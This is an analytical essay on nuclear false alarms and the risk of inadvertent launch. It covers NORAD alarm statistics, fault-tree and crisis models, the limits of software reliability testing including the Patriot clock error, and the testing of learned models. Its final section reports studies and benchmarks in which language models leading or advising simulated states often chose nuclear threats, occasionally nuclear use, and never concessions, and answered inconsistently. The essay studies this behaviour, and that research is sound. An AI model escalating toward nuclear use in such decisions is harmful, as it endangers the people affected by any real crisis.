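Domestic checks are more realistic. Members of Congress with the right clearances can question commanders and demand documents, and the Pentagon has to certify new equipment before it joins the warning system. An engineer or a military lawyer can also cite a written pledge when objecting to a design. These checks work only where officials answer to someone outside the chain of command, so they give the United States little assurance about China or Russia.

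To judge whether such a promise was kept, even an insider with full access would need a definition that governments have not published. For example, the false-track program might hide a faint track that turns out to be a missile, without anyone approving the decision or the president hearing about it. Whether that broke the American promise would depend on whether discarding a track is an action "critical to informing" the president or only routine filtering, like the filtering that warning satellites have done since the 1970s.

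## Estimating how often a false alarm could lead to a launch

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so nobody can measure directly how often one would. Analysts estimate how often serious alarms occur and how likely each safeguard is to fail, then multiply these figures. Official alarm counts cover only one country for seven years, and most of the safeguard figures are judgements.

### The counts from 1977 to 1983

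*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, contains the fullest set of counts, which are yearly figures from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
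| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers evaluated 999 possible threats and called six threat assessment conferences. They never called a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president.

Marsh explains that possible threats rose almost sixfold because the United States was bringing more sensitive sensors into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a display conference. The rise therefore does not mean that the equipment was getting worse. The lack of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also ambiguous. By then NORAD was more likely to stop and look for a fault if a sensor site could not confirm a warning, so an error that would have led to a conference in 1979 might not have led to one in 1982.

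The number of threat assessment calls is uncertain, and even a discrepancy of one matters because the total for seven years is only six. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at a radar in North Dakota set off a seven-minute call. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that it was the third such call that year, but NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978. He may have counted a call that NORAD classified differently.

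Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They caution that the lack of more recent American false alarms on the public record may therefore reflect secrecy rather than better equipment. No comparable Soviet or Russian figures are public.

### How a fault tree works

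Safety engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. They start with the accident and work backwards to the faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults would be enough to cause it, they add the faults' rates. If several things must all go wrong, they multiply the rate of the first by the probability of each of the others.

The numbers in this example are invented.

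| Part of the tree | Value |
|---|---|
| Sensor misreads a natural event | 0.4 a year |
| Computer or communication line fails | 0.3 a year |
| Software mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack | 0.2 a year |
| Test data reaches live screens | 0.1 a year |
| **All serious false alarms** | **1 a year** |
| Second kind of sensor fails to expose the error | 1 in 20 |
| Officers then report high confidence | 1 in 5 |
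| President then orders a launch | 1 in 10 |
| **Launch on a false alarm** | **once in 1,000 years** |

If launches caused by false alarms occur at random at an average rate of x a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). At an average rate of one launch every 1,000 years, the chance is about 5% over 50 years.

Each probability in the tree has to account for the failures before it. A president who hears that two kinds of sensor agree and that NORAD is confident is much more likely to launch than one who hears a doubtful report. The tree also gives a wrong estimate if one fault can defeat several safeguards. If one alarm in ten came from a fault that got past both the second sensor and the officers, a launch would occur about once every 90 years instead of once every 1,000.

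Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year and calculated how often a second would begin by chance within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped long enough to look like an attack. She found that this would happen about once in 19,500 years. But a president willing to act on a warning from only one kind of sensor would face the decision whether to launch nearly once a year. The 19,500-year figure also assumes that the two alarms have unrelated causes, which is not guaranteed because parts of the warning system share computers and lines.

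### Alarms during a crisis

The safeguards may weaken in a crisis. In a 1993 book quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough. Blair added that NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack. An alarm that officers would normally resolve at the lowest level could then reach the highest level if they did not resolve it in time.

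*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) models whether an alarm can be resolved before the time to decide on a launch runs out. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). The table uses this formula with an average resolution time (y) of 3.5 minutes. Its decision times (w) are the most likely values that Barrett and colleagues took from the 1986 model, for a country that acts on one kind of sensor.

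| Apparent attack | Time to decide | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Intercontinental missiles at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | effectively none | nearly 100% |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that both superpowers would probably feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. On that assumption, they used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of long crises.

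A simple calculation shows how such a figure can arise. At the 1983 rate, officers would evaluate 21 possible threats in a 30-day crisis. If each had a one-in-30 chance of remaining unresolved when the time to decide ran out, there would be a 50% chance of this happening at least once. The result depends heavily on what the alarms look like, and would rise to about 98% if half of them looked like submarine launches against the United States.

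The 50% is also the chance of a dangerous alarm, not of a war, because a leader would still have to order the launch. Marsh criticised an earlier version of the model, by Sennott and Crissey, for treating retaliation as automatic once time ran out. She also objected that they counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although NORAD resolved nearly all of them routinely. This objection is right for peacetime but weaker for a crisis if NORAD would have followed the rule that Blair described.

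### The 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues also accounted for the chance of a crisis and the risk in calmer times. Their fault tree has three sources of alarm: serious false alarms at any time, lower-level alarms that remain unresolved during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles a strike by the other country. For a war to start, the alarm must reach a missile attack conference or its Russian equivalent, and a leader must then order a launch.

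They did not choose a single value for each uncertain input. Their computer drew 10,000 sets of values from ranges such as these.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | Estimates by the engineer Martin Hellman; 2% counts only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Possible threats evaluated, per country | 43–255 a year | NORAD's counts |
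| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD's counts |
| Average time to resolve a lower-level alarm | 1–6 minutes | Mainly the 1986 model |
| Share of alarms that look like intercontinental missiles, not submarine missiles | 0–100% | No data |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | 0–100%, averaging 33% | One case, Norway's rocket in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0–100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

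In the main version of the analysis, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the other, they would believe one only during a crisis.

| Annual chance of inadvertent war | Alarm believable at any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both navies kept missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |
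| Median if both countries lowered their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom, so the 2% average implies far more precision than the model has. The absence of a war narrows the range only a little. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, ruled out an annual chance above 8% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, extending the record to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%.

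The inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty were the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences, the kind of missile the alarm suggested and the chance that a leader would launch. Terrorism mattered little, even though its rate was very uncertain, because ordinary false alarms were much more frequent.

The result also depends on the method used to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. If an event has not happened in n opportunities, the average estimate of its probability is 1/(n + 2). The 33% estimate for a leader deciding to launch in calm times comes from a single case, President Yeltsin's supposed choice not to launch in 1995. If Podvig is right that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, removing the case would raise the estimate to 50%, because the formula gives that value when there are no cases, not because of any new evidence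 about leaders.

Under the same formula, the number of false alarms has little effect on the estimated risk in calm times. A rough calculation with average values gives 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year for the two countries, or about 63 over 37 years. The estimated chance that the next one becomes a missile attack conference is 1/65, and multiplying by 1.7 and by 33% gives an annual risk of about 0.9%. With a tenth as many alarms, the risk falls only to 0.7%, because the formula gives each alarm a higher chance of escalating when fewer have passed harmlessly. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect. The calm-time estimate therefore mostly reflects how many years have passed without a missile attack conference.

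### Alarms on both sides at once

Two countries can also have alarms at the same time. If one country has *a* alarms per year, the other has *b*, and each alarm lasts *t* years, then an alarm in one country overlaps any alarm in the other that starts less than *t* before or after it. That window is 2*t* long, so overlaps occur about 2*abt* times per year.

If each side has 200 alarms a year and each alarm lasts ten minutes, alarms on the two sides would overlap about 1.5 times a year (2 × 200 × 200 × 10/525,600, where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year). These inputs are illustrative. The figure of 200 is close to the American counts for 1981 and 1982, but nobody has published a Soviet figure, and the ten-minute duration is an assumption.

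Nearly all these overlaps would be harmless. A few officers in each country would spend some minutes on the telephone discussing a heat source, with no sign that officers in the other country were doing the same. Serious alarms are much rarer. If each country had two a year, they would overlap by chance about once in 6,600 years.

That figure is reassuring only if the alarms are independent, which they would not be in a crisis. In 1962, American forces were on high alert for 30 days, and Soviet forces were on alert for almost exactly the same period. In a similar crisis, both sides would be watching the same events. More forces would be moving, and officers would be quicker to suspect an attack. If this raised the rate of alarms tenfold on each side, overlapping alarms would become a hundred times as frequent.

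An alarm in one country can also set off an alarm in the other. If two countries each had two serious alarms a year, and each alarm had even a 1% chance of setting off one in the other country, linked alarms would happen about once in 25 years. That is far more often than two alarms would coincide by chance.

### How precautions can spread an alarm

If a false alarm led to a launch, it would probably do so through the steps each side takes to protect its forces. If American bomber crews started their engines, as they did in June 1980, Soviet or Russian commanders might mistake this for preparation to attack and raise their own readiness. American sensors could then detect that response, and officers might take it as confirmation of the original alarm.

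Part of this chain occurred in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch led the United States to convene a threat assessment conference and take precautions. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, judged that calling the conference had been prudent. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces responded to the American precautions.

How far a chain would go depends on the chance that each step provokes another. If that chance is 10%, five further steps would follow in only 1 of 100,000 cases. At 50% they would follow in 3% of cases, and at 90% in 59%. In ordinary times the chance is presumably low, because most alarms end before the other side notices them. A crisis would raise the chance at every step.

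Bernard Bereanu modelled an extreme version in which each country's warning system automatically triggered its launch system, which then triggered the other country's warning system. Marsh, who reviews Bereanu's work, replied that the systems are not connected in this way, because people decide at each point. Paul Bracken of Yale is also concerned with connections between the two sides. His *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* begins with the outbreak of war in 1914, which he does not blame on any single dictator or event.

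Direct communication can keep a false alarm from leading to a launch. In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on emergency messages known as NUCFLASH. It seems to have remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Such a message could explain an alert that lasted half an hour, but would be much less useful if both sides had only three minutes to judge the alert.

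Faster automation could make these chains more or less likely, depending on which step it speeds up. If software halved the average time to resolve an alarm, the share of submarine alarms still unresolved at the American deadline would fall from 40% to 16%. If commanders also expected a decision in half the time, the share would return to 40%.

Faster precautions would be harmful. With an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes, about 56% of false alarms would still be open after two minutes, roughly when Strategic Air Command alerted its crews in June 1980. An automated system that acted after 30 seconds would respond to 87% of them. If the other side had also automated its surveillance and precautions, the two systems could respond to each other's precautions several times before anyone had established that the first alarm was false.

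China may rely on software to check whether alarms are real. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that its warning system probably lacks dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They report Chinese optimism that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones, and think Beijing prefers technical solutions to political safeguards that would slow its response. Software that worked would reduce the number of unresolved alarms, but if it failed, there might be no second kind of sensor to expose the mistake.

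### Whether near-misses show danger or safety

Critics of these estimates argue that past false alarms are evidence of safety. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people corrected the machine's error. A Warrior Maven commentary adds that none of the specialists its writer had consulted over nearly 40 years knew of a conference at which a president was asked to consider using nuclear weapons.

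The alternative is that the two countries have been lucky. Each alarm that ends safely can support either view, which a paper from the Hudson Institute, using Scott Sagan's phrase, calls "the catch 22 of close calls."

Statistics can settle part of this dispute. None of the 999 possible threats led to a missile attack conference, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such events would lead to one under the same conditions. The safeguards clearly work on ordinary days. But the six threat assessment conferences are too few to show how well the later safeguards work, because six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. Showing that those safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 serious alarms would take about 30,000 such alarms without a failure, or 35,000 years at the rate of 1977 to 1983. None of the six conferences occurred in a crisis like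 that of 1962, so they provide almost no evidence about the conditions that worry the modellers most.

The data are also old and come from one side. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and reran their model with false-alarm rates from zero to the full historical level. The risk fell less than the rates did. This is a weak defence of the calm-time estimate, because the result follows largely from their formula. They also had to assume Russia's system behaves like America's. Podvig (2025) finds almost no documents on Soviet and Russian incidents, but thinks memoirs and interviews make it fairly certain that the most serious ones are known. Even if he is right, we still don't know the number of minor Russian alarms, which matters in the crisis part of the model.

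The most damaging objection is that the results depend mostly on guesses about leaders and crises. Barrett and colleagues largely concede this and ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers. They think their figures for crises and terrorism are probably too high, but that the model may understate the total risk because it leaves out many ways the system could fail. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes, but this agreement is weak support because they took their crisis rate from him.

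The case for modelling this risk anyway is that governments already act on beliefs about it. Those beliefs usually rest on intuition, as a book from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US military, points out. A model at least lets people see and criticise its assumptions. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extends the same modellers' earlier work to 14 routes to nuclear war.

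Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the totals because some of the errors in the guesses cancel out. If a leader's chance of launching on a false alarm in a crisis is the same wherever the submarines patrol, an error in estimating that chance affects both results equally. The benefit of moving the submarines then depends mainly on how much longer each side has to check an alarm. The result for lowering alert half the time is less informative because Barrett and colleagues assumed that no launch could follow a false alarm during those periods, so halving the time on alert was bound to roughly halve the risk. Moving the submarines helps only if each side believes that the other has done it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a country could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack from close range.

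## Testing automated warning and decision software for conditions it has not met

Estimating how often false alarms could lead to a launch requires a failure rate for the warning software. New software has no operating record, so engineers have to work out that rate from tests. Tests can measure how well the software handles conditions like those tested, but they reveal much less about very rare failures or conditions nobody thought to include, which caused most of the famous false alarms.

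### The rule of three

Suppose a program has an unknown probability p of failing each time it runs, and it passes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is therefore where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A program that passes 1,000 trials could still fail in up to 0.3% of cases.

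The same rule applies to operating time. If false attack reports occur at random, at an average rate of x a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−xt), which falls to 5% when x is about 3/t. To show with 95% confidence that software produces fewer than one false attack report per century, testers would need about 300 years of representative operation without one. A single false report during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 years.

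Running 300 copies for one year would not solve the problem. All the copies would monitor the same sky, so a cloud that caused an error in one would cause the same error in the rest, and none would be tested on events that did not occur that year. The 300 years would also have to include crises, solar storms and wars about as often as they normally occur.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates how long it would take to test a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. The paper also considers a possible shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one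 program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after programmers fixed 23 bugs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that after software has run for some time without failing, an observer who had no earlier opinion of it should give it an even chance of running that long again before it fails. By their formula, warning software that had gone ten years without a false report would have a 50% chance of going another ten, but only a 9% chance of going another hundred.

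They also found that testing brings diminishing returns. In data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors appear early, and those that remain can cause errors extremely rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply assume that the new version is as reliable as the old one.

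Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli would partly agree, since they objected to claims of extreme reliability. They would class one false report per century, or about one per million hours, as moderate. The main obstacle to measuring the reliability of missile-warning software is therefore the lack of representative data, more than the strictness of the target.

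### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the software's time calculations.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software had to convert this count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, as one third is in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 bits and dropped the rest. GAO's figures imply that this made the calculated time about 0.000000095 seconds too short for every tenth of a second on the clock.

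The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated that this moved the predicted position by 687 metres, which implies a missile travelling at 2 kilometres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 1.7 kilometres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. In either case, the radar ignored the missile because it processed echoes only from a small area around the predicted position, known as the range gate, and the missile was outside it.

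| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137; the system loses the target at about this point |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Short tests would never have produced this failure. The software would have passed a thousand one-hour trials, and testers using the rule of three would have put its failure rate below 0.3% per trial. That estimate would have applied only to one-hour runs, and the battery had been on for four days. The designers had expected Patriot to defend against slower aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so they did not think long runs were important.

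Israeli units found the problem in time, but the US Army did not act on it fast enough. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February they reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software, but never calculated how long a battery could run before it stopped working. A simple extrapolation would have shown that the shift would reach 50%, enough to lose the target, after 20 hours.

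On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Missile warning computers also run continuously, so they need endurance tests. An endurance test would have found this fault, but only because the fault depended on running time. Another fault might depend on the date, the number of objects in view or an unusual sequence of messages, and testers cannot try every combination.

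### Simulation, replay, separate versions and proof

Simulation can supply much more test time than real operation. A thousand computers could each simulate about four months of warning data, for a total of 300 years. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing can work for systems that receive inputs slowly. They calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion standard would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million.

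A failure rate measured over 300 simulated years applies only to the conditions the simulator models. If programmers in 1960 had left echoes from the moon out of a simulator for the Thule radar, they could have run it indefinitely without discovering the false alarm those echoes caused. In a later review of Pentagon software projects, GAO found that some had tested against inaccurate models or had never tested the whole system together.

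Replaying recorded data avoids some of this difficulty because the clouds, rockets and sensor faults in it are real. It also makes it easy to check that a new version handles every past false alarm correctly. But replaying the same year a hundred times still provides only one year of evidence. Fifty years of complete recordings, replayed without a false report, would show that the software produces fewer than about one false report every 17 years, but only if the developers had not already used those recordings to adjust it. Complete recordings may not exist, since the older American satellites discarded most of their readings.

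Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

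Voting still improves reliability, but testers cannot easily measure by how much. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate might be once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

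Engineers can describe a program in a formal language and prove mathematically that it has a certain property for every input, which testing cannot do. They might prove that it never sends an attack warning without the commander's approval, or that its clock error stays below a set limit however long it runs. Attempting the second proof would have exposed Patriot's fault, if someone had thought to require it.

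Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. An engineer could have validly proved that the Thule software calculated distances correctly, assuming that every echo came from the latest pulse, and the moon would still have set off the alarm. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of how a missile appears in sensor data, so proof is most useful for the parts of a warning system that pass messages, keep time and enforce approvals.

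### Testing learned models

Developers normally test a learned model on examples that they set aside at random from its data before training. A good score shows that the model works on inputs like those in that data. It gives little information about how the model will perform on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the data.

A better test leaves a whole category of data out of training. For example, developers might train a missile-recognition model without any data on research rockets, then see whether it mistakes them for missiles. They could do the same with a season, a launch site or a type of sensor fault. If the model performs well on each category when it is left out, they have some reason to expect it to handle other unfamiliar conditions, although they can only run this test on categories they already know about.

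Developers also need to test whether the model's confidence levels are accurate, a property called calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the reports given 90% confidence are correct. Testers check this by grouping reports by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group.

A model can pass that test and still mislead officers if real events are rarer in service than in the test. Suppose developers test a model on equal numbers of missiles and harmless tracks, and its reports with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. At the Space Force's ratio of about 1,200 false tracks to each real event, the same evidence would justify only about 8% confidence. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common real events are. They know this for ordinary launches, but nobody knows how often to expect a nuclear attack.

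Some software is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs and warn that the model may be unreliable, for example by comparing new inputs with the training data or looking for unusual activity inside the model. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, considers such detectors valuable where a system has a safe alternative, such as handing control to a person or relying more on another sensor. They are less useful when nobody has time to take over, and they do not show how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

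In missile warning, a good detector of this kind should flag a real large nuclear attack as unfamiliar, because such an attack would be unlike anything on record. Officers therefore could not treat the flag as a sign of a false alarm. It would be a reason to check the raw data and the other sensors, which takes time they might not have.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs that an opponent has designed to fool it, often by making changes too small for a person to notice. Developers commonly add such inputs to the training data, but Lohn notes that defences often fail when attackers change their methods. The rule of three cannot bound this risk because it assumes that failures occur at random, whereas an enemy who found the one input in a billion that fooled the model could use it every time.

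### Lohn's brittleness estimates

Lohn, then at Georgetown University, questioned the common description of AI as brittle. He argued that neural networks often fall short even in familiar conditions and that they usually get worse gradually in unfamiliar ones.

He compared image classifiers' error rates under good conditions with the failure rates that safety standards allow. The best classifiers of 2020 still made more than one error per hundred images. A widely used industrial standard sets four levels for equipment that works only on demand, from one failure in ten uses at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest, and the classifiers met only the lowest. The shortfall is larger for equipment that works continuously. Civil aviation limits systems of low importance to one failure per thousand hours, and a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997%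 to meet that limit. The limit for the most critical aircraft systems is one failure per billion hours.

Lohn then tested how performance falls as conditions get worse. He took 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and altered them in ten ways, including blurring, darkening, adding noise and covering parts of the image. He applied each alteration at ten strengths and tested five existing neural networks on the altered pictures without retraining them.

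Accuracy usually fell gradually, but the pattern depended on the alteration and the network. Many small obstructions, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction covering the same area. Two of the networks stayed relatively accurate under changes in brightness and two others under noise, so testing with only one kind of damage could have led to choosing the wrong network for another.

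He found a similar pattern in published results for a speech-recognition system called Deep Speech 2. It got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of clearly read sentences, compared with 5.0% for people. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.6% wrong, compared with 11.8% for people. Poor conditions affected the software more than they affected people, but it did not stop working.

These results offer limited reassurance about missile warning because Lohn's altered pictures still showed the same objects. The false alarms of 1960 and 1995 came from a new kind of object, not from a poor view of a familiar one. A model trained to separate missiles from satellites might confidently misclassify a research rocket, even with clear data. Lohn also did not test people on the altered pictures, and the networks he used were not designed to handle such alterations.

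His proposal for certification is more widely useful. He suggests grouping inputs by how unfamiliar they are, estimating how often each group will occur, and setting a minimum performance for each. The table applies this method to a warning system, using invented numbers.

| Type of event | Events a year | Chance that one causes a false attack report | False attack reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 years |
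| Slightly unfamiliar | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Very unfamiliar | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 years |
| **All events** | | | **1 in 19 years** |

Very unfamiliar events are the rarest, but they cause 96% of the false reports. A developer who tested only familiar events would conclude that the system gave one false report in 1,000 years. Testers also have the least data on very unfamiliar events. By the rule of three, they would need about 60 of these events without a failure to show that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 20, and only one occurs each year.

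Some later writers are more pessimistic than Lohn. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and that military evaluations must reflect how unreliable they may be in unfamiliar situations. The first claim is too strong as a general claim about performance, since Lohn's networks kept some of their accuracy on altered images, but it is more convincing for new kinds of object or event. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) cites research finding that models are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to predict. It calls for scenario-based stress tests and a check that the training data suit the mission. The Pentagon's traditional readiness measures examine neither the training data nor how well the test data cover likely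 conditions.

### What simulated attacks can stand for

No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so developers have to train a model to recognise one at least partly on simulations. Some parts of an attack can be simulated well. Engineers can calculate a missile's path, they know how their own radars and infrared sensors respond to a given signal, and they have recordings of plumes from test launches. A simulator can combine these to simulate hundreds of missiles at once, in weather and from directions that no test has covered.

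Developers can check parts of the simulation by simulating a test launch or regional missile attack that satellites recorded, then comparing the two sets of data. They can also insert simulated missiles into real recordings of the sky, so that at least the background is real. Lohn describes a related method, domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a model trained on one source of data to work on another, such as using video game footage to train software that must recognise real pedestrians.

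Simulation is a poor substitute for real data when the data depend on an enemy's choices or on things nobody has noticed. An attacker might use an unfamiliar missile, decoys or jamming, and would probably try to disable sensors first. The warning network might also behave differently as stations lost power and messages arrived late. Programmers have to guess at all of this when they write the simulation, and a model trained on it learns their guesses.

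A test would be most misleading if the same simulator produced both the training and test data. If the simulator made every plume slightly too smooth, the model could learn to recognise smoothness as the sign of a missile. It would then score almost perfectly in the test but miss real missiles. A second simulator from a separate team would help expose such shortcuts, though both teams might make the same wrong assumptions, as the programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment apparently did.

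Simulated attacks are better evidence of failure than of success. Missing a simulated attack that experts consider realistic reveals a real weakness in a model, but a model that detects every simulated attack may still miss kinds its developers did not imagine. False alarms are easier to study because harmless events happen every day, so developers can test the model on real ones.

### Language models and nuclear decisions

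Testing large language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, differs from testing missile warning software. Warning software is either right or wrong about whether missiles are in the air, but experts can disagree about what a leader should do in a crisis. Researchers have therefore mostly studied which options the models choose and what changes those choices.

The first such studies used models that are now obsolete. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

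*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much larger test. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some prompts. They gave each prompt five times to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

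In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude never chose it.

The models often changed their answers when a prompt was repeated. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' answers vary, and shuffled the order of the options each time. A developer could change the setting to make the answers more repeatable, but this would hide how close the model was to giving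 a different answer. A more consistent model is also not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent and chose nuclear use most often.

Which country the models advised mattered more than the added sentences. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

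The multiple-choice format limits what these figures mean. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. There is also no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have chosen nuclear threats more or less often than the models.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, each played over many turns. In each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

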